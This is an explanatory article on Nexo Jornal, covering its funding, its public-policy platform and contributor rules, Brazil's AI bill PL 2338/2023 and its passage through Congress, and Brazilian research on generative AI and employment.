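# Nexo Jornal on artificial intelligence: its explainers, its policy essays and Brazil's AI bill

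## Nexo Jornal and its public policy platform

Nexo Jornal is a Brazilian digital newspaper based in São Paulo. It covers politics, economics, world affairs, culture, science and technology, and specialises in explainers, news articles that set out the background and meaning of an event or subject instead of only reporting what is new. Since 2020 it has also run Nexo Políticas Públicas ("Nexo Public Policy"), a free platform on which researchers write about policy for general readers. Nexo's articles on artificial intelligence (AI) and on PL 2338/2023, the bill for a general AI law that Brazil's Senate sent to the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025, may therefore be written by journalists or by academics, who work under different rules and with partly different funding.

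### Founders and leadership

Paula Miraglia, Renata Rizzi and Conrado Corsalette founded Nexo in April 2015 and launched it that November. Corsalette, the editor-in-chief, had been a reporter and editor at the dailies Folha de S.Paulo and O Estado de S. Paulo, according to a profile by Sesc São Paulo (2019). In Google's interview series *Newsmakers*, Luepker (2019) described Miraglia as a social scientist with a doctorate in anthropology who had spent much of her career in public policy.

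Nexo's staff say they rely largely on research by academic institutions and recognised organisations, and that they interview experts, in DRCLAS's *Nexo Jornal*, a page of Harvard's David Rockefeller Center for Latin American Studies. In 2017 the Online News Association, a professional body for digital journalists, gave Nexo its prize for general excellence among small newsrooms. In Online Journalism Awards' *Nexo Jornal*, the staff call the newspaper "a pioneering initiative on contextual journalism in Brazil" and stress its charts, video and interactive pages.

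Miraglia is the newspaper's former publisher and CEO, according to CNTI's *Paula Miraglia*, a biography from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, on whose board she sits. She directed Nexo for eight years, according to International Media Support's *Paula Miraglia* (2025), which would put her departure around 2023, and she now heads Momentum, a task force on journalism and technology. Neither biography names a successor. A nonprofit, Instituto Nexo de Jornalismo, "owns or manages" Nexo Jornal, according to its directory entry, *Instituto Nexo de Jornalismo*, from The Trust Project, an international consortium that sets transparency standards for news organisations.

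### Who pays for the newspaper

Nexo began with paid subscriptions and no advertising. The advertising market at the time helps to explain this choice. *Jornalismo nativo digital brasileiro e novos arranjos econômicos* (Couto, 2020), a master's dissertation on Nexo, describes how Brazil's digital-only outlets grew while advertising income fell, as advertisers moved their spending to Google and Facebook.

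The Trust Project instead describes Nexo as a nonprofit funded by a mix of sources "including grants, donations and advertising revenue". The funding model most likely changed after the launch, though the Trust Project does not date its entry or say when advertising began. Subscriptions may also have continued, since "including" leaves the list open.

The grants are better documented. Instituto Ibirapitanga, a Brazilian foundation, made its first donations to the policy platform in 2020, so philanthropic money had entered the business by then, whenever the nonprofit took charge. Other funders have supported the newsroom. Serrapilheira's *NEXO jornal*, a page from a Brazilian institute that promotes science, describes a project in which the newspaper produced 12 short biographies of historical Brazilian scientists and 12 interviews with young ones. By 2025, Fundação Itaú, the foundation of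 the bank Itaú, was listing both Nexo Jornal and the platform among the media it supports.

### The platform and its partners

Nexo launched the platform on 2 July 2020. Fundação Tide Setubal's announcement, *Nexo Jornal lança plataforma sobre políticas públicas*, gives only the day and month. The year comes from Ibirapitanga's first donations and the earliest pieces that Nexo shows contributors as models, all dated 2020. Miraglia argued at the time that evidence from academic research is fundamental to designing, carrying out and evaluating public policy, and that finding new ways to communicate it would widen public debate.

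Eight research bodies, none of them specialising in technology, joined the platform at the start. They included Afro, a centre on race, gender and racial justice at the research institute Cebrap; the Centre for Metropolitan Studies; Cenergia, an energy and environmental economics group at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro; the health policy institute IEPS; and the Harvard centre that hosts Nexo's description of itself. Another was BPBES, the Brazilian Platform for Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services, on whose board Miraglia also sits.

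Six foundations and institutes paid for the launch: Fundação Tide Setubal, Fundação Maria Cecilia Souto Vidigal, Instituto Galo da Manhã, Instituto Ibirapitanga, Instituto Unibanco and Itaú Social. Because of their funding, readers need no subscription.

### What contributors may write

*Orientações para elaboração de conteúdos*, Nexo Políticas Públicas' guidelines for contributors, sets out nine sections. All lengths are in characters, including spaces; 6,000 characters is roughly a thousand words.

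| Section | Who supplies the content | Required form |
|---|---|---|
| Academic work (*Acadêmico*) | The author of a published paper or a defended thesis, after a partner centre picks the work | Replies to five fixed questions |
| Basic bibliography (*Bibliografia básica*) | One researcher | Five works, up to 1,700 characters on each |
| Data (*Dados*) | Outside contributors send databases; Nexo Jornal's data team analyses them | Charts and maps |
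| Glossary (*Glossário*) | Named authors or a centre | 6 to 12 entries of 700 to 1,500 characters |
| Timeline (*Linha do tempo*) | Named authors or a centre | Dated events, 300 to 600 characters each |
| Opinion (*Opinião*) | Researchers at partner centres, or researchers whom the centres invite | 5,000 to 6,000 characters |
| Ask a researcher (*Pergunte a um pesquisador*) | One researcher | A video of up to five minutes on one question |
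| Questions science has answered (*Perguntas que a ciência já respondeu*) | Named authors or a centre | 6 to 12 questions, 600 to 1,000 characters per answer |
| Topic (*Tópico*) | The platform's own journalists | Journalism on central public issues, plus translated articles and interviews |

Nexo tightly controls the format of its list of "questions that science has answered" but leaves the substance to the contributor. The piece opens with an introduction of 600 to 1,000 characters, preferably in one paragraph. Each question must be a single sentence with a question mark. Each answer may run to two paragraphs and must include links to further reading. The piece ends with a bibliography. The introduction and answers together run from about 4,200 characters for the minimum of six questions to as many as 13,000 for the maximum of twelve, more than twice the length of an opinion piece.

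A second version of the rules, BPBES's *Orientações para elaboração de conteúdos para as seções do Nexo PP*, adds details on headlines and formatting. The headline should have 50 to 60 characters and the line beneath it at least 110, and no word should appear in both. Contributors may not use bold, italics or underlining in the text. One list on breastfeeding, which Nexo Políticas Públicas (2022) published in partnership with a chair at the University of São Paulo, begins with the question of why to breastfeed, followed by an answer covering the benefits to the child and the mother.

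That subject suits the format, because researchers broadly agree on the answers. Contributors have at most 1,000 characters for each reply, which leaves little space to set out a dispute, and the section's title implies that there is none. In practice Nexo applies the title loosely. In September 2024 the section carried a piece on what universities could do about the climate emergency over the next five years, which is a question about plans as much as findings. A writer on AI and employment would also find the format difficult, because much of what readers want to know is still unsettled.

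The basic bibliography gives a single researcher more discretion. The researcher chooses five scientific works central to a subject, names the author, publisher and year of each, and explains in two paragraphs why it matters. The annotated list is useful to newcomers, but the format does not include a second specialist who would have chosen differently. Neither version of the guidelines stops researchers from recommending their own books.

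Policy essays, signed texts in which a researcher argues for or explains a position on policy, appear mainly as opinion pieces. Their writers can go further than writers of glossaries or timelines, but the guidelines require neither a bibliography nor an opposing view. *Aos pobres, as salsichas* ("For the poor, sausages"; Campos, Jaime and Campello, 2022), for instance, appeared in May 2022 under the themes of inequality, the economy and food systems. Its partner, again the University of São Paulo chair, is named beside the text, so readers can see which centre backs the essay.

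In a newsroom explainer, a journalist frames the question, reads the research, interviews several experts and decides how much weight to give each. On the platform, the expert does most of this alone, usually after an invitation from a partner centre. Nexo or its readers may propose a question for the video section, but BPBES's version of the section lets the centre choose both the specialist and the questions. Readers learn from someone who works on the subject, but without an outsider who might question that person on a weak point. Companies, trade unions and campaign groups cannot contribute to the opinion section in their own right; their staff would need to be researchers invited by a centre.

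### What academics have found

Brazilian researchers have studied Nexo for some years. *A configuração da informação no nativo digital Nexo* analysed the newspaper's sections, genres and formats in material from two weeks of September 2017, and Rabello (2023) examined how Nexo, the fact-checking agency Lupa and the news company JOTA built their business models. Two 2025 papers for congresses of Intercom, Brazil's society for communication studies, deal with the policy platform itself. Both come from Natalie Pereira Soares's master's project at the Federal University of Santa Maria on how the platform's agenda takes shape.

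*Mapeamento de temas em políticas públicas na cobertura do Nexo* (Soares, 2025) examines all 33 items that the platform published under the theme "climate change" in 2024. Nexo gives each item between one and three themes, and Soares counted which ones accompanied climate change. Fourteen other themes appeared, most often environment, cities and management, while ten never did, including education, religion and early childhood. Of the eleven items that also carried the "cities" theme, five named Rio Grande do Sul in the headline and covered the state's climate disaster of May 2024. Soares concluded that the platform treats climate change largely as an urban problem and a matter of public management. The count covers only 33 items on one subject in one year, so it supports few conclusions about the platform as a whole.

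Soares lists 25 themes on the site, from authoritarianism to food systems, but neither AI nor technology is among them. An essay on the AI bill would have to go under a label such as democracy, institutions or the economy, where readers browsing by theme could easily miss it. She also lists two sections that the contributor guidelines do not describe, *Índex* and *Ponto de vista* ("Point of view").

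In *Prosopografia em apoiadores do canal Nexo Políticas Públicas*, Soares and Storch (2025) studied the platform's six current funders. Prosopography is collective biography, in which the researcher asks the same questions about every member of a group and looks for what they share. The material was mostly what the funders publish about themselves. Ibirapitanga and Instituto Unibanco remained from the launch. The other four were Fundação Itaú, the social entrepreneurship network Ashoka, the philanthropic Instituto Beja and Fundação José Luiz Egydio Setúbal, a child health foundation.

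The funders have close ties to one another. Instituto Beja is a partner of Ashoka, Itaú Social supports an Ashoka schools project, and Instituto Unibanco belongs to the same banking group as Fundação Itaú. Unibanco also funds Insper, a business school that is one of the platform's research partners. Soares and Storch think such ties work against a plurality of ideas, even though the funders support different causes. They also note that articles on the platform name the research partner but not the funders.

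Only Ibirapitanga published enough detail for the researchers to trace its donations. It gave the platform R$894,840 in five grants between 2020 and 2024. One grant of R$175,000 paid for a prize for scientific manuscripts on race and politics, and the other four were not tied to a specific activity. The first three grants came from Ibirapitanga's racial equity programme, and the last two, of R$250,000 each, came from a budget for other projects.

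Soares and Storch ask whether Nexo has become a "pawn" for institutions that want favourable publicity, but they do not test whether funders set its agenda. A test would need to compare what the platform published before and after each grant, or to interview the people who choose its subjects, and interviews are a later stage of Soares's project. Ibirapitanga's two programmes are racial equity and food systems, and Unibanco works on education; the platform has a theme for each of the three. This overlap is equally compatible with funders influencing the platform and with funders choosing one that already covered their causes. The four unrestricted grants are some evidence against direct commissioning. A weaker influence remains plausible, in which subjects with a funder get steady attention and subjects without one, such as technology, depend on whether a partner centre takes an interest.

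Neither paper counts authors by institution, region, sex or race. The guidelines are better evidence of who gets to write, and they describe a system in which research centres nominate writers.

### Nexo's own use of AI

Malar and Saad (2025), in *IA generativa e veículos nativos digitais*, studied how Brazil's digital-only outlets use generative AI. They started from a SembraMedia report and from the 152 members of Ajor, Brazil's digital journalism association, and looked for outlets that had publicised their AI rules or tools between January 2023 and 8 July 2024. They selected five: Agência Tatu, Aos Fatos, Agência Pública, Núcleo Jornalismo and Revista AzMina. Nexo's absence may mean that it had announced nothing by then, but it does not show that its journalists avoid the technology.

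All five outlets, which are peers of Nexo, call generative AI a tool that assists journalists and promise to tell readers when they use it. Every full policy requires human review. Agência Pública goes furthest by forbidding AI-written text in its reports, and only AzMina warns of bias in what the systems produce. Three of the outlets had built bots on OpenAI's GPT models, one to check facts, one to summarise articles and one to write up job vacancies. Malar and Saad did not compare these policies with the articles that followed, so their evidence covers only what the outlets promised.

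The policy platform's contributor guidelines do not substitute for such a policy, because neither version mentions AI. The most recent model piece in them dates from January 2021, almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The guidelines set rules for headline length and the use of italics, but none that prohibit a researcher from drafting an entire essay with a chatbot.

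## Brazil's AI bill and what Nexo has published on it

PL 2338/2023 would be Brazil's first general law on AI. It would ban a few uses, impose extra duties on uses that could seriously affect people's rights, and require developers to pay for copyrighted works they use in training. The Senate passed it in December 2024, but as of late November 2026 the Chamber of Deputies had not voted on it.

Searches by title, author and partner centre turned up no Nexo explainer or policy essay on the bill. The newspaper may well have published some, since it covers both politics and technology. Its policy platform is less likely to have done so, because the platform's partners and themes have little to do with technology. The arguments below come from the bill's drafters, business and campaign groups, and other news outlets.

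### How the Senate wrote the bill

The bill began with a commission of jurists that the Senate set up in 2022, chaired by Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge on Brazil's Superior Court of Justice. The commission had to draft a single text to replace three earlier bills, according to the transcript of a May hearing (Senado Federal, 2022). The Chamber of Deputies had already passed one of them, PL 21/2020, which consisted mostly of general principles. The jurists instead proposed specific rights and duties, and delivered their draft in December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it as PL 2338 in May 2023.

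A temporary Senate committee took over the bill, with Senator Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur, the member who reports on a bill and redrafts it. SEESP, an engineers' union in São Paulo, counted 12 public hearings and judged the process highly participatory in its *Nota Legislativa relacionada ao PL 2338/2023*. The Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), however, asked for wider participation by citizens and businesses. Gomes presented a new draft on 24 April 2024, and the institute finished its comments on 8 May. In its *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024), it said it had covered only a narrow selection of issues because of the short deadline.

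The committee later tried and failed to vote on Gomes's report. Brasil de Fato, a left-wing news outlet, blamed lobbying by technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), along with resistance from right-wing parties. Gomes kept revising, and in his last report, published by Senado Federal, he considered amendments that senators had submitted after 28 November 2024. One, from Senator Laércio Oliveira, proposed giving business confederations three seats on the SIA, the national system that would supervise the law.

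By then senators had proposed nearly 200 amendments. The parties reached a deal, and the committee approved the bill by a symbolic vote, which does not record how each member voted. The full Senate approved it on 10 December, as Brasil de Fato (2024) reported. The bill went to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, according to the legislative record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023).

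### What changed between the 2023 text and the Senate text

Both versions sort AI systems into risk tiers. They ban uses of "excessive risk", attach extra duties to uses of "high risk" and regulate the rest lightly, but the details changed considerably between the two.

| Subject | Pacheco's text (May 2023) | Senate text (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Rights | Notice, explanation, challenge and human involvement, without limiting these rights to high-risk systems | Notice, privacy and non-discrimination for everyone; explanation, challenge and human review for people affected by high-risk systems |
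| First check of a system's risk | Compulsory for the supplier before release | Generally voluntary, as good practice; compulsory for general-purpose and generative AI |
| Bans | Include harmful manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable groups and disproportionate social scoring by government | Add, among others, autonomous weapons and systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime |
| Liability for harm | Strict liability for high-risk systems, so a victim need not prove fault | Existing rules in the Civil Code and consumer law |
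| Supervision | An authority for the federal government to choose | The SIA, coordinated by the data protection authority, ANPD |
| Copyright | An exemption for data mining by research bodies, news organisations, museums, archives and libraries | Disclosure of works used, a right to refuse and a duty to pay, with an exemption for certain non-commercial uses |

*Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) would have given people broader rights than the Senate text. A person could ask for an explanation of an automated decision and receive it free of charge within fifteen days, with one extension of the same length. Under the Senate text, the right to an explanation depends on the system's tier. If a company persuades the regulator that its product is not high risk, it avoids paperwork and its customers lose rights against it.

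For high-risk systems, both versions of the bill keep the algorithmic impact assessment, a documented study of how a system may affect people's rights. Those responsible for the system must identify foreseeable harms, estimate their likelihood and severity, and describe how they will reduce them. They must also update the assessment while the system is in use. Its conclusions are made public, subject to protection for trade secrets. Companies could withhold a great deal under that exception if they define their secrets broadly.

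The Senate also created the SIA, in which ANPD would work alongside the existing regulators of sectors such as health and finance. An electricity regulator already understands power grids, so ANPD would not have to build that expertise itself. But regulators could interpret the same duty differently, and the bill gives ANPD the task of coordinating them. Penalties in both versions include fines of up to R$50 million per infringement, capped for companies at 2% of their group's revenue in Brazil.

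### A system that decides who receives a benefit

Suppose a city's welfare department buys an AI system to approve or reject applications for a cash benefit, based on records of income, employment and household size. Under the Senate text, the department would first need to check that this use is legal. The text bars government from giving people a general score for their social behaviour or personality and using it to restrict their access to public services in an illegitimate or disproportionate way. A system that applies the benefit's income rules would not fall under this ban.

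It would, however, be high risk, because the Senate's list covers systems that assess eligibility for essential services, including social assistance. The department could not avoid this classification by having an employee sign each rejection if the system's recommendation still shaped the outcome. A tool that only turned scanned forms into searchable text would probably not be high risk, since the bill exempts narrow procedural tasks that do not influence the decision.

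The company that built the system and the department that uses it would then share the duties according to their roles. Their impact assessment might find that the system wrongly rejects informal workers because their income varies monthly. The company could retrain the system, or the department could send all such cases to staff. The two would have to record their choice and check whether it worked.

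An applicant would have the right to know that the department uses AI. After a rejection, she could ask for an explanation, challenge the result and request human review. The Senate text makes the right to human review depend on the context, the risk and the state of the technology. It also replaces the fifteen-day deadline for explanations with a "reasonable" period and leaves the details to regulators. For an applicant with no other income, a two-month delay could do as much harm as the original error.

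The change in liability would matter less to her, because Brazil's constitution already makes the state liable for harm its agents cause, without proof of fault, and she could rely on that rule against the department. Someone rejected by a private employer's system would lose more from the Senate's decision to drop strict liability.

Congress is also considering PL 846/2026, a bill on the governance of AI in the public sector, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The bill could change the department's duties again.

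### The dispute over duties and innovation

*Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA* (Bioni, Mendes and Almeida, 2025) is close in form to a Nexo policy essay, but it appeared in July 2025 in Ilustríssima, a supplement of Folha de S.Paulo. A research group at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro hosts a copy whose footnote credits Folha, and nothing in the copy links it to Nexo. Bruno Bioni and Laura Schertel Mendes, who wrote the article with the computer scientist Almeida, helped draft the bill as members of the 2022 commission of jurists, and Mendes was its rapporteur. They know the bill unusually well, but they are also defending a project they helped to start.

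Their article begins in 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and other technology executives warned US legislators in Congress about existential risks and asked for extensive preventive regulation, including an agency to license AI models. Two years later, the industry's message to Congress was very different. Bioni and colleagues attribute the change partly to the companies' new alignment with the Trump administration. They then turn to Brazil, which they think should write rules suited to its own circumstances, and argue that regulation can encourage responsible innovation.

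The reversal is a good reason to distrust what companies say about regulation when the political climate changes, but this applies to the warnings of 2023 as well as to the later opposition. Brazilian legislators also can't learn from it how much an impact assessment costs or whether a small company could afford one.

Business critics focus on that practical problem. In May 2026 Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026), a São Paulo business newspaper, argued that a law meant to give companies legal certainty could create uncertainty instead if the Chamber left the text unchanged. The Senate text gives this argument some support, because it leaves regulators to settle important details, such as deadlines for explanations and changes to the high-risk list. Companies therefore cannot yet work out all their obligations from the bill. The cost would also weigh more heavily on start-ups, which cannot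 spread the expense of lawyers and testing over millions of users as a large company can.

ITS Rio had raised competitiveness and start-ups in its comments on the April 2024 draft. It also discussed regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision with some rules relaxed. The Senate text provides for sandboxes and simpler procedures for small companies. These address part of the objection, but a start-up selling recruitment software would still be in the high-risk tier from its first customer.

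Campaigners for stricter rules think the Senate had already conceded too much. A researcher named Fernandes told Brasil de Fato that the bill's controls were only "partially sufficient", because senators had removed many uses from the high-risk list and turned binding rules into "good practices". The drafting history confirms both complaints. Gomes's earlier drafts treated large-scale content recommendation by online platforms as high risk, but the final text does not. The first risk check, which was compulsory in 2023, became largely voluntary.

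On the whole, the Senate loosened the bill's general duties, which favoured companies, but tightened the rules for particular uses. Pacheco's text would have allowed police to use systems that predict an individual's chance of offending, under high-risk rules, but the Senate banned them. The Senate also added duties for generative AI and payment for creators, neither of which the jurists had included.

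Because more is left to regulators, the design of the SIA has become central. Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a research organisation that Bioni co-founded, proposed new wording to advisers of the Chamber's special committee on AI and devoted about twenty pages to the SIA. The federal government has sent Congress a companion bill to create the system. It has a legal reason to do so, because under the constitution only the president can propose laws that create or reorganise federal executive bodies. If a senator's bill gave ANPD new functions, the resulting law could be challenged in court.

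### Copyright, and Nexo's own interest

The copyright chapter divides the two sides most sharply, and news publishers have money at stake in it. Under the Senate text, a developer must publish a summary of the protected works it used. Rights holders may refuse permission, and a developer that uses their works commercially must pay them. The parties can negotiate individually or through collecting societies, which license works on behalf of many authors. The payment would depend partly on the developer's size and the effect on competition.

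Shortly before the Senate vote, Carla Egydio and Victor Drummond argued on behalf of creators in the news outlet Congresso em Foco. They argue that AI systems need very large quantities of artistic and journalistic material, and that developers have already used thousands of texts, recordings and videos. They think this could be devastating for the people who produced the material. A chatbot that summarises a news report can satisfy a reader who would otherwise have visited the newspaper's site, so the newspaper may lose income to a product built partly from its own work.

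Developers can reasonably reply that a single article contributes very little to a model trained on trillions of words, and that nobody has an agreed method for pricing that contribution. Payments might go mostly to large media groups with the lawyers to negotiate, while small outlets receive little. Developers could also train models in countries with looser rules and sell access in Brazil, which would put Brazilian companies at a disadvantage unless regulators could enforce the duty on foreign ones. Disclosure is easier to defend than payment, because publishers cannot negotiate without knowing which works a developer has used.

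Nexo could gain from the payment rule as a publisher of original journalism. It is less clear whether it would be paid for work on its policy platform, because that depends on whether Nexo or the outside researchers hold the rights. With no Nexo article on the bill to examine, it is unclear whether Nexo discloses this interest to readers. Every newspaper that covers the copyright chapter, including Folha, has the same conflict of interest.

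### The bill in 2026

In the Chamber the bill went to a special committee, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro of the Progressistas party as rapporteur. In early June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said he would work for a committee vote by 9 June and a full-house vote by the end of the month, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). On 9 June he ruled out a vote that week. Ribeiro was still writing his report, and Motta wanted an agreement with the Senate first, according to O Dia's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* (2026).

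The condition makes sense under Brazil's legislative procedure. If the Chamber changes the bill, it returns to the Senate, which can accept or reject the changes, so deputies may achieve nothing by voting for a text that senators dislike.

By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) pointed out that companies would meanwhile have no general AI law but would face strict and immediate demands from the electoral court for the 2026 campaign. On 1 October Senado Notícias reported that the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it.

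The bill was still stalled after the elections, Leitão (2026) reported on 23 November in *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, a column on the news site Metrópoles. He blames a group of deputies aligned with the large technology companies. He says they plan to delay the vote for as long as possible, then strip down the text and leave risk tiers and copyright to later regulation. His most detailed evidence concerns a different bill, on competition in digital markets. Industry associations wrote to deputies asking them not to vote on that bill, and the deputy Nikolas Ferreira celebrated its removal from the agenda. Leitão offers less direct evidence for the AI bill, where an unfinished report and the election calendar also explain some of the delay. If he is right, the plan would worsen the legal uncertainty that business critics already complain about.

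In its technical note on the bill, CGI.br, the committee that coordinates internet governance in Brazil, asks for adequate time between the publication of the Chamber's new text and the final vote. After two years of delay, a sudden vote could leave outside experts with as little time as they had in April 2024.

The bill's delays and revisions make older coverage less reliable, including any from Nexo. An article from 2023 would describe Pacheco's strict liability and fifteen-day deadline, which the Senate dropped. One from mid-2024 might list platform recommendation systems as high risk. Articles from after December 2024 should have the Senate's provisions right, but any that said a vote would take place in June 2026 are out of date.

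A new Congress takes office in February 2027. The Chamber normally shelves unfinished bills at the end of a term, but its rules exempt bills from the Senate, so PL 2338/2023 would survive. The special committee would end with the term, and the new deputies would have to decide who takes over Ribeiro's work.

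## How Nexo explains generative AI and its effects on work

As with the AI bill, searches found no Nexo article on generative AI, employment or the economic effects of AI, although the newspaper has very probably published on all three. How accurate those articles are and which risks they stress is unknown. The research they could draw on comes from economists, legislative consultants, business schools and a trade-union institute, not from Nexo.

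### How the technology works, and which descriptions have aged

A chatbot relies on a language model, a neural network that developers first train on enormous quantities of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the correct token becomes slightly more probable next time. Developers then train the model further, using human judgements of its answers and problems whose solutions a computer can check. To answer a request, the model calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

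A chatbot writes by predicting the next word, but its later training rewards whole answers and correct solutions, so the claim often found in popular explanations that it "only predicts the next word" is a poor guide to what it can do. Other statements common in 2023 no longer hold. Many chatbots now search the web, so they are not limited to their training data. They can solve difficult mathematical problems and, as agents, carry out long tasks that involve writing and running software. As older warnings noted, a model can still state something false in fluent prose and reproduce prejudices found in its training material.

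Nexo's policy platform revises old texts. Bortoletto and Guerreiro (2022) published *O aleitamento materno, em 6 pontos*, a list on breastfeeding, on 10 October 2022, and its page shows an update on 3 January 2024. A text about AI would need revision far more often, so readers of any Nexo explainer on generative AI should check its publication and update dates before relying on what it says about the technology's limits.

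### Replacing workers, assisting them and changing their jobs

Economists usually begin with exposure, the extent to which AI could do a job's tasks or help with them. They divide an occupation into tasks, score each one and combine the scores. A payroll clerk might enter data, check calculations, write to employees and settle disputes in person. Generative AI could do much of the first three tasks and little of the fourth, so the job would have a high score even though AI could not fully replace the clerk. The scores also depend on what researchers assume AI can do. A score based on the chatbots of 2023 would probably be too low for a job that today's agents can partly perform.

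Exposure to AI does not determine how many people an employer needs. Suppose ten customer service workers each become 25% more productive. Eight could now handle the old workload, and the company might dismiss two. But if lower costs brought in 25% more customers, all ten would still have work. The same tool could replace workers at one company and assist them at another, depending on demand and on how managers use the time saved.

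ITS Rio's *IA no Mercado de Trabalho*, whose subtitle is about who wins, who loses and who must wait, covers the demand for labour, the supply of skills and the experience of work, including the monitoring of employees. Monitoring matters because it can make a job worse even if the worker keeps it. Software might time every call and set a faster pace, so that the worker has to take more calls while the employer benefits from the higher productivity.

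In *A inteligência artificial vai ajudar você no trabalho ou roubar seu emprego?*, Islam, Leake and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI will help readers at work or steal their jobs. Their BBC article, which the newspaper Correio Braziliense republished in July 2026, uses charts to compare AI companies' promises about replacing workers with what is happening. It is close in form to a Nexo explainer, and checking company claims against employment data is sensible. But the question in the headline, as often happens in headlines, leaves out the call-centre worker who is still employed and under closer surveillance.

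Exposure is also uneven. ESPM, a Brazilian business school, breaks it down by income, schooling, race, sex, age, state and economic sector, and warns that AI could widen inequality as well as raise productivity. Generative AI mainly handles text, images and code, so it affects office work more directly than cleaning or construction. It could reduce inequality if it held down high salaries, or increase it if well-paid professionals became more productive while clerks lost their jobs, and an exposure score alone can't show which will happen.

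### What Brazilian employment data show

The most direct evidence for Brazil is *Inteligência artificial generativa e mercado de trabalho no Brasil*, Duque's study for FGV IBRE, the economics institute of the Fundação Getulio Vargas. Duque estimates that generative AI affects 30 million workers, about three in ten of those employed in Brazil. The effects are concentrated among those aged 18 to 29, whose employment and income have fallen. He interprets this as AI taking over tasks in entry-level jobs.

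Journalists could easily misreport the 30 million as a count of lost jobs. Most of those workers are probably still doing the work they did before, and the fall in employment and income concerns a younger and much smaller group. An article that put the total in its headline and the age group in its fifth paragraph would mislead many readers about who is losing out.

Duque's interpretation is plausible. New employees often draft routine documents, fill in spreadsheets and answer simple enquiries, all of which a chatbot does well. Their older colleagues spend more time on clients and on decisions that depend on knowing the company. An employer can also cut junior jobs simply by not replacing people who leave. Young applicants would notice this long before it appeared in the national unemployment rate.

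Other causes could produce a similar pattern. Young people change jobs often and tend to suffer first when companies stop hiring, and Brazil's very high interest rates in 2025 gave companies a reason to stop. To isolate the effect of AI, an economist needs to compare young people in exposed occupations with those in less exposed ones, before and after the tools spread. A similar comparison among older workers would show whether the whole occupation was shrinking.

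AI's effect on employment is harder to measure than its effect on pay. Unemployed people have no current occupation, so researchers must infer their exposure to AI from something else, such as schooling or a previous job, and first-time job seekers have only their schooling. Also, a graduate who can't find an office job and starts delivering meals informally still counts as employed. Income data would register part of that loss, which is a good reason to study both employment and income, as Duque does. His subtitle calls the evidence "initial", and a careful explainer would describe it that way too.

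DIEESE (2025), a research institute founded by Brazil's trade unions, published a journal issue with the Ministry of Labour that approaches the subject from the workers' side. One article reviews research on AI, work and inequality to argue for regulation. Another examines how former students of Senac, a large vocational training network, use generative AI in their jobs. It covers only graduates who have jobs, so it can show how AI assists people but would miss anyone AI had kept out of work. It therefore cannot settle whether Duque is right about entry-level hiring.

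### A more optimistic study from abroad

The analysis for Brazil in the consultancy PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) is more optimistic. Headcount grew by 52% in the companies most exposed to AI and by 36% in those least exposed, while wages grew by 24% and 17%, respectively. Productivity growth in the most exposed companies was 1.4 times that in the least exposed.

These figures are evidence against the idea that companies exposed to AI are shrinking, but they do not show that AI made those companies grow. Software and finance companies are highly exposed and might have expanded quickly anyway. Companies with more money can also afford more staff and new tools. PwC advises businesses on adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

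The barometer is more useful on entry-level work, where it partly agrees with Duque. PwC reports 35% growth since 2019 in "seniorised" entry-level roles, which are AI-exposed jobs for beginners that demand skills once expected of experienced staff. Other entry-level roles declined. A company could therefore employ more people overall while offering fewer openings to school leavers with no experience. PwC studies companies and types of job, while Duque studies workers, so a rise in one set of figures and a fall in the other can both be true. AI cannot explain all of the change PwC reports, however, because PwC's figures start almost four years before ChatGPT's release and cover the pandemic.

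PwC also finds that the most exposed jobs are adding tasks that need empathy, judgement and creativity 2.5 times as fast as the least exposed ones. This fits the view that AI takes over routine work and leaves people with the rest, but it is little evidence of whether they like the change. A support agent who once took both easy and difficult calls might now get only the difficult ones.

### What the AI bill would do for workers

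Policy on AI and employment has to deal with two separate problems, because employers may use AI to make decisions about workers or to do their work. PL 2338/2023 is much stronger on decisions about workers. The Senate text treats AI systems as high risk if employers use them to recruit and assess candidates, evaluate performance, or decide on promotions and dismissals. A candidate rejected by such a system could ask for an explanation and challenge the result.

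Someone who loses a job to a chatbot would have no comparable right, because no system assessed that person. The bill relies instead on guidelines, which public bodies would draw up to reduce job displacement, encourage training and strengthen collective bargaining. The guidelines could influence government programmes and union negotiations, but the bill does not entitle displaced workers to retraining or require employers to pay for it.

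Nazareno, Garnitskiy and Lima (2026), legislative consultants at the Chamber of Deputies, examine how the bill treats employment and training. The study presents their own views, not the Chamber's. They contrast predictions that AI will replace workers on a mass scale with the argument that it will complement workers and create new occupations. They argue that AI follows the pattern of earlier technological innovations, which reorganised labour markets.

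The historical comparison is a fair answer to the assumption that automation must permanently reduce the number of jobs. It is less reassuring for individual workers, because those who lose old jobs often do not get the new ones. The comparison also weakens if AI can learn new tasks almost as soon as companies create them. A two-year course in a skill that AI acquires in the meantime would waste public money and the student's time, so short courses linked to actual vacancies are probably safer.

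Brazil's constitution has promised workers protection from automation since 1988, but it leaves the details to ordinary law, and for decades Congress did not supply them. The bill's guidelines would be a modest step towards keeping that promise. Unions have reason to want more, such as compulsory negotiation before large dismissals. Employers can answer that such a rule would discourage hiring and that nobody can reliably tell which dismissals AI has caused, for example when a company loses customers and buys new software in the same month.

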